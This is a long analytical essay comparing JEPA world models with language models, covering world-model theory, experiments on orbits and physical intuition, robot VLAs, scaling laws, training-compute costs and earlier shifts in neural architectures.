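In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it cannot achieve together. For example, it might have to bet that ten identical shoves will tip either at most six cups or at least seven. If each shove has a 0.7 probability of tipping a cup, the second bet is better. If the bets change to at most seven or at least eight, the first is better. The point at which the agent switches therefore reveals the probability that its behavior relies on, even if nobody trained it to state one.

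The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment whose rules don't change, and that it can always get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails when an action can't be undone, such as breaking a cup. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent sees only in part. Neither version applies to agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of that kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

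Since the theorem holds regardless of how the agent learned, a language-model agent that could achieve a wide enough range of long programming goals would have to contain a model of how programs behave. It would have to contain a model of a kitchen only if it could also achieve such goals there. LeCun could also cite the theorem, because it supports his view that planning requires a world model. The disagreement is then about whether engineers have to design the world model or ordinary training will produce one.

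Whether a language model contains a world model also depends on what "contain" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can view even a policy, which only chooses actions, as implicitly containing a world model. By that standard almost every useful agent has one, so it is more informative to ask how good an agent's world model is.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical gravity

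Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had never seen. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits in the 17th century, but Isaac Newton went further and found the law of gravity, which explains the orbits and much else.

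To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little more, this time to output the force on each planet. A network that already relied on that law should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fit its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

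They also developed a more general test and applied it to Othello. They label each board position 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few labelled games, and see how it labels new ones. If φ(*x*) is the board that a sequence of moves *x* leads to and *m*(*x*) is the network's label, the two scores are

$$R = \Pr[m(x)=m(x') \mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')], \qquad D = 1-\Pr[m(x)=m(x') \mid \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')]$$

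*R* is high if the network gives the same label to different games that reach the same board, and *D* is high if it often gives different labels to different boards. Both are needed because a network that labels everything 0 has a perfect *R* and a *D* of zero.

The networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, rather than by the board itself. This weakens the Othello-GPT result without contradicting it. A probe may recover the whole board from a network, but when the network has to learn something new, it may rely on a cruder summary that was good enough for its original task.

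These were small networks trained on a single kind of data. Newton's law appears many times in a commercial language model's training data, and the model can write a program that applies it, but it is less clear whether the model uses that law when it predicts what a particular cup will do. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) summarizes research in which language models lost track of a changing state or failed after small changes to a problem's structure.

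LeCun and Balestriero added to the criticism with a study on October 29, 2026. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, a small, well-trained model in the study formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This suggests that making a language model bigger is an inefficient way to give it a world model, though the biggest companies may be able to afford it.

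If language models acquire world models from ordinary training, there will be no distinct moment when something replaces them. People will notice only that each new version makes fewer mistakes about the physical world, and the companies that lead now will probably keep their lead. The orbit experiment suggests that progress could still be uneven, because a model that predicts well on familiar problems may fail on new ones.

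### Generators that grow into world models

Google DeepMind, Nvidia and World Labs are betting on models that generate the future in full. Because few videos record people's actions, Google's first Genie model learned from internet videos without action labels. It inferred a hidden action between one frame and the next, as Wang and colleagues describe. A player could then use these actions to control a simple two-dimensional game. According to Quartz, Genie 3 creates photorealistic worlds in which AI agents can learn by trial and error.

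Nvidia makes its Cosmos line, which includes Cosmos 3, for companies that want to build their own world models for robots and vehicles. One offshoot, Cosmos Policy, predicts video and chooses a robot's actions within the same system. It is similar to the planners in LeCun's design, except that it still generates video.

World Labs' newest model is the one built most like a language model. The company's *Atlas* (2026) introduced it on September 1 as an "autoregressive diffusion transformer" trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. The model uses the same kind of network as a language model and also generates each piece of output from what came before. Instead of picking a token from a list, as a language model does, a diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains.

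Atlas also attaches a position in space to each image it receives. Given two or three photos of a building, it can usually reconstruct it faithfully from other angles, and it generates whatever the photos don't show. Its videos can last up to a minute. World Labs reports that Atlas's performance improves with more computing and expects this to continue, an argument language-model companies have relied on for years.

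In most of the demonstrations, however, the only action is moving the camera. A model can learn what a table looks like from behind without learning what happens when someone shoves a cup sitting on it. Atlas is therefore stronger evidence that generators can learn geometry than that they can learn the consequences of actions.

On September 28, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD. Fei-Fei Li is to become AMD's chief scientist, and the companies expect to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approve. World Labs had already raised $1 billion from investors including AMD and Nvidia, according to IBM, but still wanted to scale up and get "closer to the hardware".

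This suggests that training large generators is too expensive for most independent startups. It doesn't show that language models are absorbing world models, because AMD makes chips and does not run a leading language model. Google, which has the chips, a leading language model and Genie, is in a much better position than those startups. If generators keep improving steadily with more computing, companies that are already large will probably produce a series of better video tools, games and robot simulators.

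### Testing the physics

LeCun objects that a convincing video doesn't show that its generator has learned how things behave. *Beyond World Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes producing plausible images from keeping track of objects and how they change. Meta's robot experiment supports this, since a robot planning with Cosmos failed to pick up and place a single object, but Meta itself had adapted Cosmos.

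IntPhys 2 tests physical intuition more directly, using scenes that check whether a model treats it as impossible for objects to vanish, change shape, jump from place to place or pass through one another. 雷峰网 reports that Pascale Fung of AMI Labs presented results from several such tests at ICML in July 2026.

| Test | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2: physically impossible events | Nearly perfect | Generative models 55.6% or lower; JEPAs higher, but below people |
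| PhysBench: 10,000 questions about objects and how they behave | 95.9% | Best vision-language model below 52% |
| PAI-Bench: questions about videos of robots, driving and similar scenes | 93.2% | Vision-language models about 65% |
| DeepPhy: physical reasoning by agents | 64.7% | Claude 41.2%, Gemini Pro 35.2% |

Fung has an obvious interest in these results, and one of the models compared was GPT-4o, from 2024. Language models have improved so much since then that the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of December 2026 perform. They do show that a model could be fluent and good at describing pictures but poor at judging what is physically possible.

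In their survey, Wang and colleagues found similar faults in the generators themselves. Objects appear or disappear for no reason, shapes drift in long videos, and the same action can have different results at different times. They attribute these faults to training that teaches a generator which images tend to follow which, but not the laws that produced them.

The orbit experiment suggests that even perfectly accurate predictions wouldn't prove that a model had learned the underlying physical laws. This applies to JEPAs as much as to generators. LeWorldModel failed on new background colors, which shows that it had learned something narrower than how blocks move. Vafa's test would be worth running on a JEPA trained on the same orbits. If the JEPA needed far fewer examples to predict the forces, that would support LeCun's view much more strongly than another comparison of video quality.

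### Robots built on language models

Robot makers already combine language models with physical control. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a language model that can also take in images. Developers then train it on recordings of robots, so that it responds to an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" with movements instead of words.

The simplest VLAs write movements as tokens. If a robot arm needs 7 numbers for each small movement, a model that plans 16 movements at a time has to generate at least 112 tokens, and each token requires a pass through a network with billions of parameters. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) cites speeds of 1 to 3 decisions a second for the largest version of RT-2, an early VLA from Google, which is slow for a task like catching a slipping cup. Newer systems such as π0 keep the language model but pass its output to a separate generator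 that produces all the movements at once. Generators of this kind can run 30 to 100 times a second.

A VLA is like the fast mode in LeCun's design because it goes straight from a situation to an action. It follows spoken or written instructions, which the JEPA planners can't do, but it doesn't have to predict the effects of its movements. In the interview with Gamble, whose firm invested in AMI Labs, the case for world models over VLAs is that what a VLA learns is tied to one robot's body, whereas a cup, for example, falls the same way for every robot.

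Developers can get some of that benefit without giving up the language model. Generalist, a robotics company, combines ideas from both approaches and has trained on roughly 500,000 hours of recordings from people wearing sensors during everyday tasks. That is about 31 times the waking life of a four-year-old, so it isn't the efficient learning LeCun has in mind, but it may be enough to make robots that customers will buy.

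Researchers have also put JEPAs inside VLAs while keeping a large language model at the center. VLA-JEPA trains the system to predict the embeddings of future states as well as to choose actions, which helps it learn the effects of its movements. JEPA-VLA instead feeds the output of a video encoder, already trained as a JEPA, into an existing VLA to give it better visual information.

Lee tried the opposite and removed the language model. A small frozen network turns the instruction into numbers, a JEPA predicts the next state, and another small network generates the movements. The trained parts have fewer than 20 million parameters and make a decision in 10 to 14 milliseconds on a laptop chip. With two cameras, the system succeeded in 40% of 200 attempts at the long tasks in LIBERO-10, a standard simulated test. Its success rate was only 10.5% with one camera.

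Existing policies, including some without large-scale pretraining, do better on LIBERO-10, so the shortage of training data does not fully explain the gap. One researcher's first attempt, trained in under three hours, is weak evidence of what a well-funded version could do. Still, keeping the language model looks like the safer choice for now for a company that wants a capable robot soon.

### JEPA as an extra lesson for language models

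The same mixing is happening in systems unrelated to robotics. Dubois arranges several training methods in order, from ordinary language models to JEPAs.

| What the network predicts | Training data | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | About 10¹³ tokens of text | The starting point |
| Several tokens at once | The same text | 15% higher score on a programming test |
| A compressed summary of the text to come | The same text, slightly processed | Better mathematics and reasoning |
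| Its own next internal state | The same text | Better planning, and up to 3.3 times faster output |
| The embedding of a future observation, given an action | About 10⁹ recorded examples | Planning for robots |

DeepSeek has already used the second method in one of its main models. The first four methods all work with ordinary text, so a language-model company can try any of them in its next training run without building anything new. The last step is harder because recordings of actions are about 10,000 times scarcer than tokens. This scarcity may matter less than it seems, since V-JEPA 2-AC learned mostly from video without action labels.

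LLM-JEPA, which LeCun helped to develop, adds JEPA training to a language model directly. It uses pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as a request in English and the computer code that fulfils it. Alongside the usual loss for next-token prediction, the training program penalizes the distance between the embedding of the code and a prediction of it made from the English:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{English})) - \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code}) \rVert^2$$

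The first term keeps the model able to write, and the second pushes it to represent what the two texts have in common. (The squared distance here stands for whichever measure the developers choose.) LLM-JEPA did better than ordinary fine-tuning on several tests, including generating code and solving school mathematics problems. The method needs matched pairs, which most text on the internet doesn't provide.

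VL-JEPA, from LeCun's former group at Meta, makes a bigger change by predicting the embedding of the answer to a question about a video, instead of the answer's words. "The cup fell over" and "the mug tipped" have few words in common, so a token predictor has to learn both phrasings, but their embeddings can be almost the same. A small decoder turns the embedding into text only when someone needs to read it. With the same training data and video encoder, VL-JEPA outperformed a conventional model while training half as many parameters.

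Halving the number of parameters or raising a test score by 15% is useful, but language-model companies make improvements of this kind every year. They could adopt all these methods without changing what they sell, in which case few users would ever hear of JEPA.

### The language area of a larger system

LeCun himself expects language models to remain as components. He has compared them to Broca's area, a small region of the brain that helps turn thoughts into speech, and told Gamble that "language will serve as an interface to a system that thinks".

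LeCun's proposal counts as a replacement under the definition of a successor used so far, because the world model would be the core of his system. VLA-JEPA is an example of absorption, because the language model still interprets the scene and the instruction, while the JEPA mainly improves its training.

Many systems will fall between the two. If a language model proposes ten plans and a world model picks the best, which of them works out what to do depends on how good the proposals are. If each plan has an independent 10% chance of working, a perfect world model raises the chance of success from 10% to 65%, so it contributes most of the system's ability. If each plan has a 90% chance, it adds at most 10 percentage points. The same product could therefore shift from one description to the other as its language model improved, even if its design stayed the same.

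Even a replacement in LeCun's sense might leave today's leading companies ahead. By LeCun's own account of how fast breakthroughs spread, a language-model company could copy a world model within months of seeing that it worked. A company with an excellent world model but no language model would still need one, though it can already download good ones free.

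## How far results have improved with scale, and what catching up would cost

All three forecasts depend partly on how quickly JEPA systems improve as they grow. Most so far are tiny compared with language models, and rivals can't copy a good world model until someone builds one. Meta's researchers have published results for several sizes of encoder and, since October 2026, for predictors of up to 8 billion parameters.

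### From I-JEPA to V-JEPA 2.1

I-JEPA learned from still images, so its training data contained no motion. V-JEPA, its 2024 successor, hides parts of a video and predicts their embeddings from the rest. Researchers compare such encoders mainly on two tests, using a small classifier on top of the frozen encoder.

Something-Something v2 tests motion recognition with short clips of people handling objects. A classifier has to tell, for example, whether someone pushed an object off a table or only nearly did, which is hard to see in a single frame. Epic-Kitchens-100 tests anticipation with 100 hours of first-person cooking video. Each clip stops one second before an action begins, and the system gets credit if its five best guesses, from 3,568 possible actions, include the right one.

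The V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 scores below come from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), and those for the newest version come from *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026).

| Encoder | Parameters | Hours of video | Motion recognition | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA (2023) | 600 million | None | At least 21 points below V-JEPA | – |
| V-JEPA (2024) | 600 million | About 135,000 | 74.3% | – |
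| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | 300 million | Over 1 million | 73.7% | 32.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 600 million | Over 1 million | 74.0% | 36.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | Over 1 million | 75.3% | 38.0% |
| V-JEPA 2, sharper video | 1 billion | Over 1 million | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (2026) | 1 billion | Over 1 million | 76.9% | 38.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | Over 1 million | 77.7% | 40.8% |

The I-JEPA comparison comes from *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), the original V-JEPA paper. V-JEPA's hours of video are an estimate based on the length of the public collections that make up its 2 million videos.

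Motion recognition improved most when training switched from pictures to video. In the two years since, it has improved by only 3.4 points. At 600 million parameters, V-JEPA 2 did no better on the motion test than V-JEPA, although it was trained on several times as much video. The extra video mostly helped with recognizing what things look like.

Anticipation has improved more clearly with size. The gains shrank as the encoder grew, from 3.8 points for the first 300 million extra parameters to 1.5 for the next 400 million, although Assran and colleagues call the improvement linear. The results fit a gain of 2 to 4 points per doubling of parameters better than a straight line. If each further doubling added 2.4 points, as the last one did, reaching 60% would take an encoder of about 500 billion parameters.

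Nobody knows how high a perfect system would score, because people in kitchens are not fully predictable. In one clip the cook went on to wash the sink, but turning on the water would have been an equally sensible guess.

These scores also don't reflect some of what changed in V-JEPA 2.1. At 1 billion parameters, it did slightly worse than V-JEPA 2 on both tests but nearly halved the error in estimating how far away things are. V-JEPA 2's training error was calculated only on the hidden parts of the video, so training did little to preserve local detail about the visible parts. For V-JEPA 2.1, Mur-Labadia and colleagues calculated the error on the visible parts as well.

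In a 300-million-parameter version, this change alone cut motion recognition accuracy from 72.8% to 62.5%. Also applying the error at several layers of the network brought it back to 72.1%. The improvement in depth perception, which helps a robot grasp a cup, came mostly from a better training method and only slightly from scale.

### Where V-JEPA 2's four points came from

Assran and colleagues started from a 300-million-parameter encoder that averaged 84.2% across six tests of recognizing motion, actions and objects. They raised the average to 88.2% with four successive changes.

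| Change | From | To | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 2 million videos | 22 million videos | 1.0 |
| Larger encoder | 300 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | 1.5 |
| Longer training | 90,000 steps | 252,000 steps | 0.8 |
| Longer, sharper clips | 16 frames, 256 pixels wide | 64 frames, 384 pixels wide | 0.7 |

The four-point gain removed a quarter of the errors. The larger encoder and longer training together took about nine times as much compute and cut the error rate from 14.8% to 12.5%, a relative reduction of about 5% for each doubling of compute. Language models improve at a similar-looking rate: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each doubling of their size or training data lowers the loss by only a few percent. Classification error and next-token loss are different quantities, so this doesn't show that JEPAs scale as well as language models,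 but small gains per doubling are no reason to dismiss JEPAs.

The small effect of more data is harder to interpret because the encoder trained for the same number of steps on both collections, so the larger one gave it more varied clips but not more of them. Larger encoders also benefited more from the larger collection. In a separate comparison, carefully selecting the YouTube videos without increasing their number added 1.4 points.

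### The same results for less computing

Better training methods may do more for JEPA than larger budgets. In *LeVJEPA*, Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) trained video encoders with SIGReg, the penalty from LeJEPA, which let them drop the slow copy and the predictor. They also randomly discarded 95% of the patches in each clip. On a small collection, a mid-sized encoder used less than a seventh of the computing of V-JEPA 2 and came within a point of it at recognizing objects. Across three encoder sizes, computing fell by a factor of 5.6 to 20.8.

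The saving helped less with recognizing motion. When Kuhn and colleagues trained three methods with the same amount of computing, LeVJEPA recognized 40.4% of actions in Something-Something v2, compared with 42.5% for V-JEPA 2 and 43.6% for VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels. VideoMAEv2's lead on the test that depends most on motion is awkward for LeCun's argument, though these were small training runs. With more data and a larger encoder, LeVJEPA reached 55.0%. Kuhn and colleagues, who include LeCun and others at AMI Labs, say they don't yet know how it behaves at the scale of the largest video models.

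Another method replaces the slow copy with a teacher, an encoder that is trained beforehand and then frozen. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, 2026) reports that this method outperforms V-JEPA 2 with the same amount of compute, and that even a small, mediocre teacher produces a good student.

Not every reported gain is convincing. *UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a motion-recognition score of 78.1%, the highest so far. It also reports 77.2% for a much smaller encoder, which would nearly match V-JEPA 2's best billion-parameter version. That would be an unusually large reduction in model size, and the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

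### A scaling law for robot predictors

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its number of parameters and the computing and data used to train it. Language models have followed such laws over many orders of magnitude, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), so developers can train small models to forecast the performance of far more expensive ones. This made spending large sums on training much less risky.

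JEPA got a comparable result only in October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They describe theirs as the first scaling law for JEPA to pass a test of extrapolation, meaning that it correctly forecast results beyond the range used to fit it. If *C* is the computing used in training, the prediction error is

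$$L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C} + E$$

Here *E* is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and *A*, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. With γ at zero, this is an ordinary power law, in which every tenfold increase in computing removes the same share of the remaining avoidable error. The extra term allows that share to change with scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of the avoidable error is

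$$\frac{d\ln(L-E)}{d\ln C} = \alpha - 2\gamma\ln C$$

so a positive γ means that each tenfold increase helps more than the one before. A formula with an additional constant can also fit a given set of points more easily, which makes the successful extrapolation important. It is still unwise to extend such a curve very far, because a small mistake in γ grows with scale.

A steady fall in prediction error can produce a fairly sudden improvement in a robot's abilities. In a simulated kitchen, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could handle objects in tasks that required looking ahead. On object-handling tasks, models with 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after grasping something, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

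Across these models, lower prediction error went with better planning. In the Push-T study, planning stopped improving while prediction got better. The two findings may be compatible, because the Push-T study followed models through training and measured single-step predictions, whereas Zholus and colleagues compared models of very different sizes and measured errors that build up over longer predictions.

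The law covers only the predictor. Every model used to fit it had the same frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, and when the team tried the older V-JEPA 2 encoder, larger predictors did not improve predictably. Predictable progress therefore depended on first finding a suitable encoder, and the law cannot be used to estimate what a larger encoder would add.

Early scaling laws for text also needed correction. The first influential analysis recommended putting most extra computing into larger models. Chinchilla, a later model with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by training on four times as much text with the same amount of computing. The advice for world models could change just as much, particularly because recordings of actions are scarce. The RoboJEPA collection has only 6,692 hours of them, less than half the time a four-year-old has been awake.

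### What the models know about physics

IntPhys 2 tests whether models can recognize physically impossible events. It measures physical understanding more directly than tests of recognizing a push or predicting a cook's next move, which a model might pass without understanding why a cup falls. In Pascale Fung's results, the best generative model scored 55.6%, while random guessing would score about 50%, so the generative models had learned very little that this test could detect. The JEPAs scored higher, which is evidence for predicting embeddings, though people still did much better.

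JEPAs have also beaten systems built on language models at anticipating actions. PlausiVL, an 8-billion-parameter system designed for the task, scored 27.6% on Epic-Kitchens-100, while even the smallest V-JEPA 2 encoder scored 32.7%. These scores are for predicting cooking actions one second ahead. V-JEPA 2 is less accurate when predicting further ahead, and it can only choose actions from a fixed list.

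Assran and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model, connecting V-JEPA 2 to a language model and training the combined system to answer questions about videos. It scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a broad test of video understanding. It scored 44.5% on MVP, which uses pairs of nearly identical videos and gives credit only if both answers are right. Both were the best results at the time for systems of about 8 billion parameters.

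All these scores predate the strongest language models of late 2026, so the JEPAs' lead in physical understanding is well supported for 2025 but uncertain for December 2026.

### What half a billion dollars would buy

AMI Labs has raised about a billion dollars. Suppose it spent half of that on a single training run, renting Nvidia H100 chips at $2.50 an hour. That would buy 200 million chip-hours. An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and a well-run training job might achieve 4 × 10¹⁴. The total is

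$$\frac{5\times10^{8}}{2.5} \times 3600 \times 4\times10^{14} \approx 3\times10^{26}$$

operations. At $4 an hour the money would buy 1.8 × 10²⁶. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) assumes a more efficient 50% of the theoretical speed, which at $2.50 would give 3.6 × 10²⁶. Reasonable assumptions therefore change the answer by a factor of about two.

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use to train their best models. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold each year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, they now use between 3 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

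| Training run | Operations | Cost at the same prices |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest RoboJEPA runs that could handle objects | About 10²² | $17,000 |
| V-JEPA 2's largest encoder | About 3 × 10²² | $50,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $35 million |
| Half of AMI's funding | 3 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |
| Largest language models, end of 2026 | About 3.5 × 10²⁷ | $6 billion |

The last row is an extrapolation, and companies with newer chips of their own would pay less than the table suggests. The V-JEPA 2 figure is also rough, because it is based on an estimate that training would take about seven years on one A100, an older chip. Training at full resolution throughout would have taken 60 years on that chip, and the researchers' shortcut made it 8.4 times faster.

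Half of AMI's money would buy roughly a tenth of the computing used in a current frontier run, which is about what the largest runs used in early 2025 and 10,000 times what V-JEPA 2's largest encoder needed. The company could not spend all of this computing on one attempt, because it has to test many designs first. If the final run used a quarter of it, that would be about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times GPT-4's total.

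Some prototypes from LeCun's circle are much smaller than those in the table. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for driving in 20 hours on one A100, about $50 worth of computing. They built it on a frozen encoder from another family, DINOv3, because DINOv3 had worked better for planning than V-JEPA 2 in earlier tests.

### Why the comparison could mislead

A JEPA might need far less computing than a language model to reach the same ability. LeVJEPA's savings came within about a year of V-JEPA 2, and a 300-million-parameter encoder anticipated actions better than a system 27 times its size. If the best design were 12 times as efficient as today's language models, half of AMI's money would be enough to match a frontier run. Nobody has measured how the two compare in efficiency, because no JEPA does the work that people pay language models to do.

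Video takes a lot of computing. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) estimates that a billion-parameter V-JEPA 2.1 encoder needs 3.8 × 10¹³ operations to encode one 32-frame clip, which lasts four seconds at 8 frames a second. With the same number of operations, a language model of the same size could read about 19,000 tokens, or roughly two long book chapters.

Training a model on as much video as a four-year-old has seen would cost less than $3,000. Training takes about three times as much computing as encoding alone, so one pass through the child's 16,000 waking hours would use about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video and still has nothing like a four-year-old's grasp of the physical world. A shortage of computing or ordinary video can't explain that difference.

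Larger encoders cost more to train. A single pass through 10 million hours of video with a 100-billion-parameter encoder would take at least 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A laboratory with half a billion dollars could afford that run, but not many failed attempts. Discarding most of each clip, as Kuhn and colleagues did, would make the run much cheaper if the motion results held up.

Spending more on computing also doesn't provide more recordings of actions. A company that trained a predictor a thousand times larger on the same 6,692 hours would probably repeat the data until further repetition stopped improving the predictor.

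### Three curves

If world models improve gradually, their test scores and practical abilities should both rise steadily with each increase in scale, and the first useful products should appear long before the systems match language models. If they overtake language models suddenly, a graph of today's results might look much the same as in the gradual case. But either world models would improve faster with scale than language models do, turning a small disadvantage at $17,000 into a large advantage at $17 million, or many abilities would appear together past some threshold. If language models absorb world modelling, their scores on physical tests should rise at least as fast as those of separate JEPAs, and the best results should come from combining the two.

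The published results best fit gradual improvement. Recognition and anticipation have improved by a few points with each generation, and RoboJEPA's prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Object handling appeared suddenly above 10²² operations, which is a reason for caution, but this happened in one narrow field and did not make robots generally capable. The video-question results give absorption some support, as does the fact that Meta, which also builds language models, produced the largest JEPA predictor.

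None of these measurements comes from law, programming or office work, so they don't indicate how quickly a world model would spread beyond physical tasks. They also cover only a very small scale. Training a JEPA with 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times RoboJEPA's threshold for handling objects, would cost about $17 million in computing. AMI could afford that many times over. If it also found enough robot data and published the results, comparing them with the forecast from smaller models would show whether the curve gets steeper.

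## How earlier architectures overtook their predecessors

Most evidence on JEPAs still comes from small experiments, as it once did for other architectures. Four earlier changes of architecture are well documented: the move to convolutional networks in image recognition, to neural networks in translation, and to transformers, first for text and then for images.

### From zip codes to ImageNet

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across a picture, so it can recognize a shape wherever the shape appears. LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten zip codes in 1989. Companies were using such networks by the late 1990s, according to *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023).

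Most vision researchers still preferred to choose by hand which features of a picture to measure, such as edge directions, and then train a simple classifier on them. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun and two colleagues as saying that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012.

That year a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs get five guesses at which of 1,000 kinds of object a photo shows. The error rate is the share of photos for which all five guesses are wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists the results:

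| Year | Winner | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Convolutional network | 6.7% |

A three-person team in Toronto built the network now called AlexNet. Its best-known error rate, 15.3%, comes from a version trained on extra images. The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so hand-designed features had stopped improving.

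The rest of the field switched within about a year. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and nine teams beat Toronto's 16.4% error rate. This fits LeCun's view that nobody keeps a lead for long once a method visibly works.

Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011. The contest's photo collection was already about as large as it was in 2012, when a convolutional network first won, so one might have won earlier if someone had tried. The date of a neglected method's first clear win can depend on when someone tests it properly.

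### Translation before and after 2016

For years, the best translation programs were phrase-based. They counted how often each phrase in one language matched a phrase in another, then pieced together a likely translation. Sennrich's timeline in *NMT* traces neural translation back to a 1987 system with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. The next entry, a purely neural system for real text, dates from 2013.

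Researchers also put neural networks inside phrase-based programs, and for a while these hybrids performed better than either method alone. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) compared the approaches on English-to-French translation using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. A phrase-based system scored 33.3 and a neural network 34.8. Letting the network choose among 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based system gave 36.5. From these results, one could reasonably have predicted that phrase-based translation would absorb neural networks.

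Two years later, the purely neural systems were ahead. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016) charts the University of Edinburgh's English-to-German BLEU scores, but uses a University of Montreal system as the neural entry for 2015. The syntax-based systems used grammatical structure as well as phrase counts.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
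| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 |

In a single year, neural translation went from 3.1 points behind the best older method to 2.6 points ahead. The 2016 translation contest confirmed the change. Human judges ranked 102 systems from 24 institutions (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*). Among systems trained only on the contest's data, Edinburgh's neural systems came first or tied for first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016, *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*).

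Among the older methods, a system based on hand-written rules still came first in English-to-Russian translation, and a phrase-based system tied for first in Finnish-to-English.

In September 2016, Google's researchers presented a neural replacement for the company's phrase-based translation system. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) report in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that it made 60% fewer errors on average in a test on simple, isolated sentences. They also note that perhaps the first neural system to surpass the best phrase-based one did so by only 0.5 BLEU. Translation fits Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version comes first, although neural systems went from slightly worse to clearly better in about two years.

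Neural translation needed a lot of data before it showed any promise. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of English-to-Spanish system on different amounts of text:

| Words of training text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

Neural and statistical machine translation performed equally well when trained on about 15 million words. At 2 million words, neural translation was so much worse that a researcher might have concluded that it was not worth pursuing.

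Companies also adopted neural translation while it was still brittle. One of Koehn and Knowles's neural systems, trained only on translations of the Koran, turned the German for "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls". LeWorldModel fails in a similar way on new background colors, and the translation case suggests that such failures need not prevent adoption. However, robot makers have few recordings of actions to train on, while translation companies had hundreds of millions of words.

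### Transformers in text and pictures

The neural networks that won in 2016 were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. LeCun told Manyika that the paper introducing it already had about 700 citations before it was presented at a conference.

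The transformer was not an obvious winner in 2017. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) mentions it alongside a translation system built from convolutional networks, and Sennrich's timeline describes several architectures as competitive that year. By 2020 the transformer was the standard for language, according to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Recurrent networks had led translation for only a few years. If world models replace language models, the first successful kind could also be replaced within a few years.

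Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the transformer to images with almost no changes. Their vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and treats each square like a word. When they trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million photos, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Convolutional networks have an advantage on small datasets because their design assumes that neighboring pixels are related, which a transformer has to learn.

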